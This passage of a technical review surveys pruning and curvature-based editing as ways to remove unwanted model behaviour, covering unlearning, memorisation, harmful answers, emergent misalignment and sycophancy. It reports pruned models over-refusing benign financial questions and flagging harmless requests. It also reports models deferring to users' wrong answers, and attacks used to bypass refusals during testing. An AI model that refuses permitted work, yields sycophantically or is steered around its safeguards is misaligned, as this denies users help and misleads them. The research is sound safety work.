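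School biology is closely related to the target, and the Wikipedia retain set evidently didn't protect it. The two may be entangled, or the retain data may have included too few biology examples. The experiment can't show which, because McKinney and colleagues used only general Wikipedia text as retain data for the biology steps.

The removal did not last either. Fine-tuning for 200 steps on related biology papers restored nearly all the lost accuracy on the biology questions, though reapplying the original K-FADE update partly suppressed it again.

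### Forgetting invented authors

The ToFU benchmark tests whether a model fine-tuned on questions about invented authors can be made to forget some of them. Researchers can compare the result with an exact reference, a model that never saw those authors. McKinney and colleagues applied a single K-FADE step to Llama-2-7B, with all the remaining authors as the retain set. The main results for forgetting 10% of the authors were as follows.

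| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Answer overlap, retained authors | Answer overlap, forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| SOUL | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

SimNPO is a fine-tuning method designed to avoid the instability of gradient ascent. SOUL is a second-order method that uses only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. Model utility combines scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts. Answer overlap measures how closely the wording of the model's answer matches that of the correct answer.

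Forget quality is the p-value of a test for a difference between the unlearned and retrained models, based on how strongly each prefers correct answers to similar wrong ones. A value near zero means the models clearly differ, but a high value means only that the test found no difference. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, K-FADE scored 0.87 and SimNPO 0.63. The test found no difference from retraining in either case, so the gap between the scores means little. On the harder 10% task, K-FADE was the only one of these methods that the test couldn't distinguish from retraining.

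K-FADE still badly damaged the model's knowledge of the retained authors. Their overlap score was 0.98 after retraining but 0.52 after K-FADE, even though the curvature estimate used data about these authors. The difference was much smaller for real authors, who scored 0.92 after retraining and 0.90 after K-FADE. So the quadratic penalty was worst at protecting the facts most similar to the target. Some of the forgetting was also crude. When asked which genre a forgotten author wrote in, the retrained model invented an answer, horror, while the K-FADE model produced a garbled run of names. The forget-quality test doesn't detect this because it measures the probabilities of prepared answers.

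McKinney and colleagues' experiment on a smaller model, Phi-1.5, is more relevant to compensation because it replaced K-FAC with a diagonal matrix, which ignores the links between weights. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well. The diagonal version could also reach a high forget quality, but only by changing the model's outputs on the retain set far more and losing substantial utility. The off-diagonal curvature terms, which compensation also depends on, therefore matter for limiting damage in a language model.

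Fitting the full EK-FAC matrix on this small task took about as long as retraining, but using K-FAC or a smaller sample was faster with little loss. On larger models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, fitting time grew roughly in proportion to model size.

### No direct test on sycophancy or toxicity

No study appears to have applied OBS compensation to sycophancy, toxicity or a similar behaviour and compared it with deletion alone. Shapira and colleagues deleted weights to reduce sycophancy. They first excluded the weights that mattered most to the behaviours they wanted to keep, then set the highest-scoring of the others to zero. They protected those behaviours only by choosing which weights to delete, and did not adjust the remaining weights.

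The nearest relative is a method for reducing stereotypes by Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*. It builds on GPTQ, a widely used way of rounding weights to 4 bits. GPTQ applies the OBS formula to rounding: instead of forcing a weight to zero, it forces the weight to its rounded value and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate. Proskurina and colleagues add a penalty to the error that this compensation minimises. They run pairs of sentences through the model, one stereotyped and one not, and record a layer's inputs for each as X₀ and X₁. The new weights W′ must then minimise

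‖(W′ − W)X₀‖² + ‖(W′ − W)X₁‖² + α‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖².

The first two terms preserve the layer's output, while the third shrinks the difference between its outputs on the two sentences. If a single weight's input is 1 for one sentence and −1 for the other, and α = 0.1, the best new value is 2/(2 + 0.4), or 83%, of the old one. If the input is the same for both sentences, the weight doesn't change. The Hessian here includes the target examples, which looked like a mistake earlier, but the third term uses them to shrink the difference between outputs rather than only to preserve them.

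Fair-GPTQ worked well on some models. One test uses questions that invite a stereotyped answer when the right answer is "unknown". Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 35.6% on it before rounding, 33.3% after GPTQ and 58.9% after Fair-GPTQ. Its accuracy on a common-sense test was 62.3% with GPTQ and 60.6% with Fair-GPTQ. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPTQ cut the score on the stereotype test from 30.1% to 14.0%, and Fair-GPTQ brought it back only to 26.7%. OPT-6.7B's general performance suffered more, with perplexity rising from 10.8 to 13.2.

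A higher α did not always help. On the Mistral model, raising α to 0.25 lifted the stereotype score to 75.5%, but at 0.5 the score fell to 39.5% and common-sense accuracy dropped to 54.8%. Proskurina and colleagues also tested unrelated sentence pairs as a control. Bias didn't fall and performance dropped further, so the improvement came from the matched pairs rather than from disturbing the weights.

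Fair-GPTQ shows that an OBS-style update can carry information about an unwanted behaviour. It doesn't show that compensation beats plain deletion, because it deletes nothing and its baseline, GPTQ, already compensates. The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run on sycophancy, because Shapira and colleagues' procedure already selects the weights to delete and supplies both sets of examples. Someone would need to delete those weights, measure the model's sycophancy and its willingness to accept good corrections, then apply the OBS update and measure both again.

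## What does a model lose when its low-curvature directions are deleted?

Optimal Brain Surgeon has to adjust the surviving weights because weights interact. An alternative is to delete combinations of weights that, according to the estimated curvature, don't interact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) to stop language models from reciting their training data. Their method adjusts nothing after the deletion, so the study doesn't test compensation. But they scored the edited model on dozens of tasks, so their results are unusually informative about what else the deletion harms.

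### Directions instead of weights

A direction in weight space is a pattern of changes to many weights at once. With two weights, raising both together is one direction, and raising one while lowering the other is another. For each matrix W that they edit, Merullo and colleagues take these steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and record K-FAC's two matrices, A for the inputs and G for the output gradients.
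2. Find the eigenvectors of both. Each pairing of an eigenvector uᵢ of G with an eigenvector vⱼ of A gives one direction for W. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ, the product of the two eigenvalues.
3. Calculate Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ, the amount of W that lies along each direction.
4. Rank the directions by curvature and keep the highest until they make up a chosen share of the total. Set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest, then convert back to ordinary weights.

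No step of the edit uses a target set, whereas K-FADE starts from the gradient of a target loss. However, Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* says that the team used some known memorised passages to decide which layers to edit and how heavily. For OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, they chose to keep 60% of the curvature in two feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

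### Why the surviving directions don't move

In these coordinates, K-FAC's approximation to the Hessian is diagonal, with entries λᵢμⱼ. Its inverse is also diagonal, so the OBS update sets the deleted coefficient to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Deleting several coefficients at once also leaves the rest unchanged, and it raises the loss by ½ΣλᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², summed over the deleted coefficients.

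In the earlier two-weight example, the sum direction had a curvature of 1.8 and the difference direction 0.2. Suppose the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, so the output is 2 on the input (1, 1) and 1 on (1, −1). The sum direction has 90% of the total curvature, so a 60% threshold deletes the difference direction and both weights become 1. The output on (1, 1) is still 2, but on (1, −1) it drops to 0. The average loss rises by 0.05, and no adjustment along the sum direction could reduce this increase.

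This holds only to the extent that K-FAC approximates the Hessian accurately. The true Hessian also links the three edited layers to one another, so compensation might still have helped, but Merullo and colleagues didn't try it.

Merullo and colleagues also rank directions differently. They use curvature alone, while *EigenDamage* uses the predicted damage, which is proportional to curvature times the squared coefficient. Deleting a direction with a curvature of 0.01 and a coefficient of 10 raises the predicted loss by 0.5, while deleting one with a curvature of 1 and a coefficient of 0.1 raises it by only 0.005. Merullo and colleagues' rule would delete the more damaging direction first. That may suit their purpose, since deleting directions that hardly affect the loss would probably remove little memorisation. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project to reproduce the study on the 1B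 version of OLMo-2, aims to compare the two rankings. Its page gives code and the figures to expect from the original paper, but no results of its own.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier studies of memorisation, which Merullo and colleagues review, mostly found that the loss on an exactly memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change to the relevant weights spoils the recall. This method assumes the opposite, so why should deleting *flat* directions remove memorisation?

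The Hessian for a dataset is the average of the Hessians for its examples. In the two-weight case, the input (1, −1) on its own has a curvature of 2 along the difference direction, the same as (1, 1) has along the sum direction. Because (1, −1) makes up 10% of the data and (1, 1) makes up 90%, the average curvatures are 0.2 and 1.8. If (1, −1) were one input in a million, the average curvature along its direction would be 0.000002.

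Memorised examples tend to depend on different directions, so averaging curvature over all examples reduces it in each of those directions, while a mechanism that many examples share keeps its curvature. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) estimate that averaging scales a memorised example's curvature by roughly one over the number of examples.

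Even the claim about single examples has exceptions. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature with respect to a model's inputs instead of its weights, and found that this curvature did not reflect how many times each example was duplicated.

On this account, a flat direction is one that the data used to measure curvature rarely activates. It may hold a memorised web page, but it may also hold a skill that the data rarely requires. The separation between memorised and ordinary text in OLMo is also only partial. At layer 22, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions about 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, and ordinary text activated the tenth with the highest curvature 26% more strongly than memorised text did.

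### Less recitation

To test recitation, Merullo and colleagues collected passages from the training data that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens after a 64-token prompt. They used half for tuning and half for testing. In a second test, the model had to finish 512 famous quotations that were not used for tuning.

They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to delete. They also tried a simpler baseline that doesn't use curvature. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into components ranked by size, then drops the smallest.

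| OLMo-2 7B | Original | BalancedSubnet | K-FAC edit | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly, % | 99.9 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Quotations recited exactly, % | 99.9 | 60.0 | 16.1 | 17.5 |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 23.59 | 22.84 | 22.49 |
| Agreement with original ranking of next tokens | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

All three methods suppressed the kind of passage used for tuning, but BalancedSubnet left most of the quotations intact. The model edited with BalancedSubnet also often produced nonsense. When asked for the opposite of up, it answered "down" and then repeated the word "measure". The model edited with K-FAC usually wrote fluent text with altered details. For example, it placed Privet Drive, from the Harry Potter books, in London, though it could still recite the opening of the US Constitution.

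Both methods made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by 20% with the K-FAC edit and by more with BalancedSubnet, but BalancedSubnet kept the ranking of likely next tokens closer to the original. Which method disturbed the model less therefore depends on the measure. On the 1B model, BalancedSubnet also had the lower perplexity.

SVD's results suggest that curvature doesn't explain the whole effect. On the 7B model, SVD and the K-FAC edit differed by only about seven quotations out of 512, and SVD's perplexity was slightly lower. Curvature helped more on the 1B model, where 27.7% of quotations survived the K-FAC edit and 39.6% survived SVD. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest components of a weight matrix may happen to line up with the high-curvature directions. They noticed some odd text after SVD, but their benchmark tables omit SVD, so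 it isn't clear which method does less harm to particular abilities.

The suppression was also incomplete. After the K-FAC edit, shifting the position of the prompts raised the average length of exact recitation from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed the memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

### Facts and sums go too

Merullo and colleagues group the damage by type of task. After the deletion, the model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with the source text. It kept 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on arithmetic. These ranges cover selected tests, and some results fall outside them.

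| Test | Original | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Trivia with the source supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
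| Sports understanding | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

Multistep arithmetic kept only 40% of its original score. BalancedSubnet did far less harm to arithmetic and to these two tests of memory, but much more to some other tasks, and it removed much of the model's ability to judge sentences about sport. The two edits have similar averages over the 27 reasoning tasks of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, 47.5% and 46.3% compared with 49.9% originally, so anyone who checked only the average would miss these losses.

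Deleting low-curvature directions can damage a model's arithmetic while leaving its reasoning mostly intact. In one math problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and edited models worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160, and wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave the correct total of 260, but the edited one gave 220. Some other pairs of answers differed more, but benchmark scores also suggest that the damage is narrow. The score on computer science questions stayed at 26%, while the score on mathematics questions from the same benchmark fell from 23% to 16%.

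Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may lose arithmetic because it had memorised many sums, or because it calculates them with precise mechanisms that little else uses. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. How common a fact is seems to affect whether the model retains it. Accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed, while accuracy at naming who runs a company, among the rarest kinds of fact tested, fell by 78% relative to the original model.

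The loss of arithmetic may come partly from the data used to estimate curvature. If so, adding more arithmetic to those 20 million tokens would raise the curvature along the directions that arithmetic uses, and the edit would keep more of them. The choice of calibration data made a large difference to mathematical performance in compression experiments with SparseGPT, but nobody seems to have tried adding arithmetic to the data for the Goodfire edit.

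K-FAC may add to the problem, because it can greatly underestimate curvature when inputs and gradients are both large on the same few tokens. *Beyond Variance* (2026) argues that factual knowledge is stored in directions along which activations vary little but the loss is very sensitive. A method that underestimated that sensitivity would delete facts too readily.

Curvature-guided pruning does not always seem to hurt arithmetic. *Less is MoE* (2026) used Fisher information to prune models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks. After pruning, most of the answers to a set of arithmetic problems that had skipped the working became complete step-by-step derivations. However, a complete derivation can still give a wrong total, and the edited model's answer about the sheep would probably have counted as complete.

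These losses are also relevant to CrispEdit, in which Ikram and colleagues treat low-curvature directions as the safe ones to edit along. Those directions are safe only for abilities that the curvature data represents well.

### Where the separation holds

The method worked best on an image classifier with 86 million weights. Merullo and colleagues trained it on photographs after giving 10% of them random labels, which it could learn only by memorising. The edit cut recall of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share of the same images labelled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, though a model trained without the random labels reached 77.2%. SVD removed as much memorisation but recovered fewer correct labels (58.9%) and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%.

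Random labels are errors, so forgetting them can only improve a model. Arithmetic and rare facts are useful, and this difference may explain why the same kind of edit improved the classifier but damaged the language model.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 on smaller networks, where they could calculate each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They added 500 images of random noise, each with an arbitrary label, to a standard set of small photographs. When they kept only the 45 sharpest directions in the network's first layer, it classified photographs about as well as ever but gave the assigned label to fewer than 30% of the noise images. This separation therefore doesn't depend on K-FAC, but it does depend on the layer, since no cut-off in the last layer separated the photographs from the noise.

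What the model loses also depends on the data used to calculate the curvature. In a network trained with 10% wrong labels, editing all the layers together separated memorisation from general ability only when Bernstein and colleagues calculated the curvature from correctly labelled images. When they used a sample of the full training set, editing all the layers together no longer separated the two, although some individual layers still did. This is the earlier argument for keeping target examples out of the Hessian, and it weakens the claim that the method needs no labels, since someone has to know which examples to leave out.

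Bernstein and colleagues also worked out when a useful feature gets lost along with the noise. In a linear model with n training examples, r useful features and d noise features of variance 1, a useful feature stands clear of the noise only if its variance exceeds

1 + √(d/(n − r)).

With 100 noise features and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. Below it, the flat directions mix signal with noise, so deleting them removes some of both. Deleting nothing worked best when labels were rarely wrong.

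They distinguish the method from unlearning because it can't select what to forget. In a separate test, they took one noise image at a time and deleted the nine sharpest directions of that image's own Fisher matrix. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed, but average accuracy on all the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. The noise images evidently shared some directions, so deleting one image's directions also lowered accuracy on others.

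A rule that deletes only flat directions will leave sycophancy in place if the model is often sycophantic in ordinary conversations, because the directions involved will have high average curvature. The rule might delete a less frequently used skill first, such as recognising when a user's correction is right.

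## How much damage does targeted pruning do without compensation?

Compensation has to work better than simply deleting well-chosen weights and leaving the others alone, which already does little damage for some behaviours. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) made several models much less able to give harmful answers by zeroing between one weight in 200,000 and one in 100,000. Neither this study nor the others of its kind adjusted the remaining weights, so the results measure the damage that compensation would have to repair but don't test whether it could.

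### How B-TAP selects weights

Orgad and colleagues call their method Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP). It gives each weight w the score

s = −wg,

where g is the slope of the loss on the target responses. Deleting the weight moves it by −w, so s is a first-order estimate of how much the deletion would raise that loss. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 scores 0.1, so deleting it should make the target response less likely. With a slope of +0.2 it scores −0.1, and deleting it should make the response more likely. (The original paper writes the score with the opposite sign.) Keeping the sign matters in practice: when Orgad and colleagues deleted weights from the wrong end of the ranking, the models became more harmful.

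This is the score Maheri and colleagues used in ZK-APEX, without its curvature term. Because it uses the plain −log p loss, it gives little weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. K-FADE's modified loss avoids this problem.

For the retain set, B-TAP ignores the sign of wg, since a change in either direction is unwelcome. Shapira and colleagues, who later applied the method to sycophancy, average |wg| over the retain examples. If the slopes on two examples are 0.3 and −0.3, the average slope is zero, as expected near a minimum, but the average size is 0.3. This makes the retain score similar to the OBD saliency, which is half the average of (wg)² when the curvature is taken from the empirical Fisher matrix. The retain score is therefore a rough measure of the curvature along each weight, but it doesn't capture the interactions between weights that compensation uses.

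B-TAP selects the fraction q of weights with the highest target scores, excludes any that are also in the top fraction p for the retain set, and zeroes the rest in one step. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, q was 0.004% and p was 0.07%. B-TAP zeroed at most about 0.001% of all weights, so if that figure holds for Llama, most of the candidates must have been excluded. Many of the weights that matter most to harmful answers in this model evidently matter to ordinary answers too.

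Orgad and colleagues calculated the scores from 412 harmful requests and 412 ordinary instructions. They took the answers to the harmful requests from a copy of each model with its refusals disabled. They set p and q using another 100 harmful requests.

### Fewer harmful answers

An automatic classifier rated each answer from 0 to 1 according to how fully and usefully it complied with a harmful request. The models refuse most such requests, so the tests used attacks that bypass refusals. The table gives scores for the hardest condition, which combined two attacks. The middle columns show the result that did best on the tuning requests while lowering accuracy on factual questions by no more than five points.

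| Model | Tuning requests, original | Tuning requests, pruned | New requests, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The effect was much weaker on new requests. The original Llama model scored 0.67 on them, so pruning removed only about half of the harmful behaviour. The larger Qwen model kept more of it. The last column may not come from the same deletions as the one before it, but the gap is large enough to matter for any claim that the removal is surgical.

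Pruning worked better against most of the other attacks. One that used ten languages became over 99% less effective on all three models. Against another, Llama's score fell from 0.43 to 0.24 at the highest attack strength but rose from 0.22 to 0.25 at a moderate strength.

Two controls suggest that the choice of weights explains the effect. Deleting random weights of similar size, with the same number from each matrix, changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness less than deleting the top-ranked ones and, on Llama, damaged instruction following more.

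### What else changed

Orgad and colleagues describe general ability as largely intact. The losses are modest on standard tests and larger on tasks close to the target.

| Measure | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen 14B, original | Qwen 14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, % correct | 68 | 64 | 69 | 65 |
| Average of several language tests, % | 63 | 58 | 66 | 62 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
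| Benign requests wrongly called harmful, % | 2 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Refusals to explain why a request is harmful, % | 50 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Refusals of benign financial questions, % | 2.3 | 70.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

A loss of four or five points is large for so few deletions, since random deletions of the same size caused no loss. The pruned Llama model also refused most ordinary questions about money. Qwen 14B usually answered them, but it began 73% of its replies with an apology, which it never did before pruning. Standard benchmarks would not have detected this damage. Orgad and colleagues chose financial advice for the test because models learn to refuse some requests on the subject, such as those about insider trading, so damage was likely to appear there.

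They conclude that the models lost the ability to produce harmful content but still understood it. With refusals bypassed, the pruned models could explain why a request was harmful, though a judge model's rating of Qwen's explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 5. The false alarms in the table come from the same test, so Llama became noticeably worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests the underlying knowledge remained.

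### When does a behaviour separate cleanly?

Different kinds of harmful answer seem to depend on some of the same weights. To test this, Orgad and colleagues selected weights using requests from one category, such as malware, excluding any that also belonged to the category they would test. Deleting those weights sharply reduced harmful answers in unrelated categories, such as hate speech. The weights selected for different harm categories overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with those selected for trivia questions.

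This separation is much clearer in models that have had safety training. When the loss on factual questions was limited to five points, B-TAP cut harmfulness by 92.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 47.5% in the pretrained-only version. OLMo-3-7B shows how the difference develops, because its makers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The figures are the largest reductions in harmfulness within the same five-point limit.

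| Stage of training | Reduction, refusals working, % | Reduction, refusals disabled, % |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1 | Not tested |
| Extension to longer texts | 70.4 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| Training on preferred answers | 98.0 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 72.8 |

After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning mostly made the model refuse more, and the benefit shrank once refusals were disabled. Pruning damaged the ability to produce harmful content itself only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, fits this pattern. Pruning reduced its harmful output by 65.5% with refusals working and by 12.2% without them. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind, so the comparison can't prove that safety training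 is the cause. Size may matter as well. In the Qwen family, pruning could not separate the behaviour at 1.5 billion weights, could separate it with significant collateral damage at 7 billion, and separated it most easily at 14 and 32 billion.

Not every ability can be removed this way. When Orgad and colleagues used B-TAP to try to remove factual knowledge, trivia accuracy and the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. They take this as evidence that facts are entangled with other abilities. This evidence is weakened by the harmfulness score, which rewards specific and relevant information, so a model that had forgotten many facts would score lower for that reason alone. Testing whether the model could still answer questions about a supplied text would have been more informative.

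### Preventing a behaviour from spreading

B-TAP can also be used before an unwanted behaviour appears. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues studied this effect using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one subject and had it answer 1,000 more prompts. They used those answers to score the weights of the original model, deleted weights based on those scores, and then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. It learned to give bad advice on the subject as readily as an unpruned model did, but it misbehaved less on other subjects. After training on extreme sports, for instance, an unpruned model described a scam when asked how to make quick money, while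 the pruned one suggested buying cheap goods and reselling them.

The reduction appeared for every model and subject, and deleting weights chosen using one subject's data often worked for another subject. Deleting random weights didn't have this effect, and deleting the weights for harmful answers helped only occasionally, so the two problems seem to be mostly separate. The damage was less predictable than before. In Qwen 14B, deleting the weights chosen using the extreme-sports data significantly lowered coding ability.

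### Sycophancy and good corrections

Shapira and colleagues deleted far fewer weights: 1,000 from each model, or about one in ten million. They first protected the 0.005% of weights in each matrix that mattered most to the retain set. They ranked each remaining weight against the others in its matrix, so that matrices with large slopes would not dominate the list. The table shows the percentage of new questions on which the models gave up a correct answer.

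| What the user does | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the same wording as the target set | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| Says they want a particular answer | 57.7 | 38.7 | 73.6 | 36.0 |
| Objects after the model has answered | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| Gives an argument for a wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |

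Random deletions changed these figures by no more than half a point. The reduction carries over to forms of pressure not used to choose the weights, but much sycophancy remains. Deleting the chosen weights had no consistent effect on other behaviours called sycophancy, such as praising a user's poor work.

Pruning hardly reduced general ability. Across 12 tests of reading, knowledge, code and learning from examples, the average score fell by 0.4 points for Llama and did not change for Qwen. A few individual scores changed more. For example, Qwen lost 3.6 points on a broad test of academic knowledge and 3.7 on one of two coding tests.

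Pruning mainly made the model worse at accepting good corrections. Shapira and colleagues measured how much a claim in the prompt changed the log-odds of an answer. Each one-unit increase in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Claim in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
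| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| User doubts a right answer | 3.33 | 2.97 | 14.05 | 8.53 |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 | 1.57 | 17.20 | 11.29 |

On Llama, pruning reduced the influence of a user's wrong assertion by 35%, but it reduced the influence of a correct assertion from a reliable source by 53%. Such a source multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 460 before pruning and by only about 17 afterwards. The results were better on Qwen, where the influence of wrong assertions fell by 42% and that of correct ones by 25%. The two percentages for each model are not strictly comparable because they come from different questions, since a correction is only useful when the model starts out wrong. Even so, the effect on Llama looks more like a general reduction in responsiveness to assertions than a specific reduction in sycophancy.

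Shapira and colleagues then ran the selection again, using only prompts in which the model yielded to a reliable source. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen were also on the sycophancy list. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, the overlap was 84.7% in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen, which is about the highest overlap to be expected. Weights selected for trivia questions overlapped by 1% or less, so the shared weights are not just the ones the models use for any factual question.

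The retain set contained no corrections from reliable sources, so the method wasn't set up to spare the weights the model uses to process them. Obvious next steps are to add such corrections to the retain set and to delete only the weights that the two lists don't share, but Shapira and colleagues report neither test.

### Larger and cruder cuts

Earlier methods deleted much larger parts of a model. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) cut connections between whole components of GPT-2 Small. They aimed for high loss on the unwanted behaviour and no rise in loss on anything entirely unrelated. They trained a mask over the model's 11,611 connections and found 12 to remove. Removing them lowered the average toxicity score of the model's replies to toxic prompts from 0.453 to 0.328, while the loss on ordinary web text rose only from 4.264 to 4.280.

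Li and colleagues also tried replacing each cut connection with its average value instead of zero. This version cut 84 connections and lowered toxicity further, to 0.280, while the loss on ordinary text fell to 4.180. This roughly resembles compensation, because it preserves the constant part of the missing signal. The comparison is suggestive at best, since they trained the two masks separately and with different settings.

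*Dissecting Language Models* removed whole neurons. It divided each neuron's average activity on the target set by its average activity on the retain set, deleted the neurons with the highest ratios, and repeated. In a version of OPT with 6.7 billion weights, accuracy on general text fell by 5% when accuracy on computer code was cut by about 35%, and by 20% when code accuracy was cut by about 80%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text.

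Toxicity was easier to remove. In GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic comments fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama 2, the share fell from 1.5% to zero, and its general knowledge score dropped by 0.6 points. These percentages represent few comments, since 1.5% of the 1,000 comments in such a test is only 15.

The paper rejected Hessian-based pruning because it required too much computation, citing the slower method from Frantar and colleagues. SparseGPT had already made the computation practical, so it is no longer a good reason to leave out compensation.

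*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that needs no gradients. It computes each weight's Wanda score (weight size times input size) on the model's unsafe responses and divides it by the same score on its safe ones. The weight's size almost cancels, so the ratio mainly reflects how much more active the input is during unsafe responses. Weights that share an input therefore get nearly the same ratio, which makes the method closer to deleting neurons than it first appears.

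Si and colleagues delete 10% of one matrix at a time, recalculating the scores after each deletion, until they have removed 3% of the model. That is at least 3,000 times the share that B-TAP deletes. Their results on Mistral-7B were as follows.

| Measure | Original | All 3% in one pass | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, % | 22.8 | 11.2 | 1.17 |
| Refusals of benign requests, % | 22.7 | 36.3 | 46.0 |
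| Usefulness, out of 10 | 8.07 | 2.70 | 7.13 |

The step-by-step version searches over several sequences of cuts and keeps the ones that best preserve safe responses. It also chooses which matrices to cut, whereas the single pass cuts 3% from all of them, so recalculating the scores explains only part of the difference. Even the better version refused twice as many harmless requests as the original model. On two larger Mistral models, these refusals rose less, by about eight points, but usefulness still fell by about one point.

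### What could compensation add?

There is no direct experimental evidence on this, so the argument here is an inference from the damage plain deletion causes and from how the OBS update works.

Compensation can't add much where there is little damage to repair. After the sycophancy deletions, average general ability was within half a point of the original, a difference too small for most tests to detect. The harmful-answer deletions lowered it by four or five points, so compensation could help more there, and it could help even more after the 3% cuts to Mistral. Recovering as large a share of the losses as ZK-APEX did would be worthwhile, but the deleted weights are spread across many layers, and a layer-wise update would have to treat each layer separately.

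Adding a compensation update to B-TAP would take little compute. Deleting 1,000 weights affects at most 1,000 rows, and a layer-wise method would change only those rows. But it could change thousands of weights in each row, so the edit would no longer have the small size that makes these results attractive. Researchers would also have to measure all the side effects again.

Over-refusal is a harder problem, because it may result from the removal itself. Orgad and colleagues think that some of the deleted weights normally suppress refusals. If the retain set included benign financial questions, compensation would push the model's outputs on them back towards the original. But if harmful financial requests produce similar inputs at the same layer, compensation would also restore the model's tendency to answer those, much as it brought the target back in the earlier two-weight example.

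The same applies to good corrections. "I think it's B" and "a professor says it's B" may well produce similar activations in the relevant layers. An update that fully restored the model's response to the professor would bring back much of its deference to the user. If the two behaviours are entangled, no adjustment of the surviving weights can avoid this conflict.

Shared weights do not prove entanglement, since the two behaviours may still depend on different directions. B-TAP cannot distinguish these cases because it can only set weights to zero. Shapira and colleagues also point out that their score omits interactions between the deleted weights, so two weights with low scores could matter a great deal together. Curvature might therefore be more useful for choosing the edit than for repairing it afterwards.

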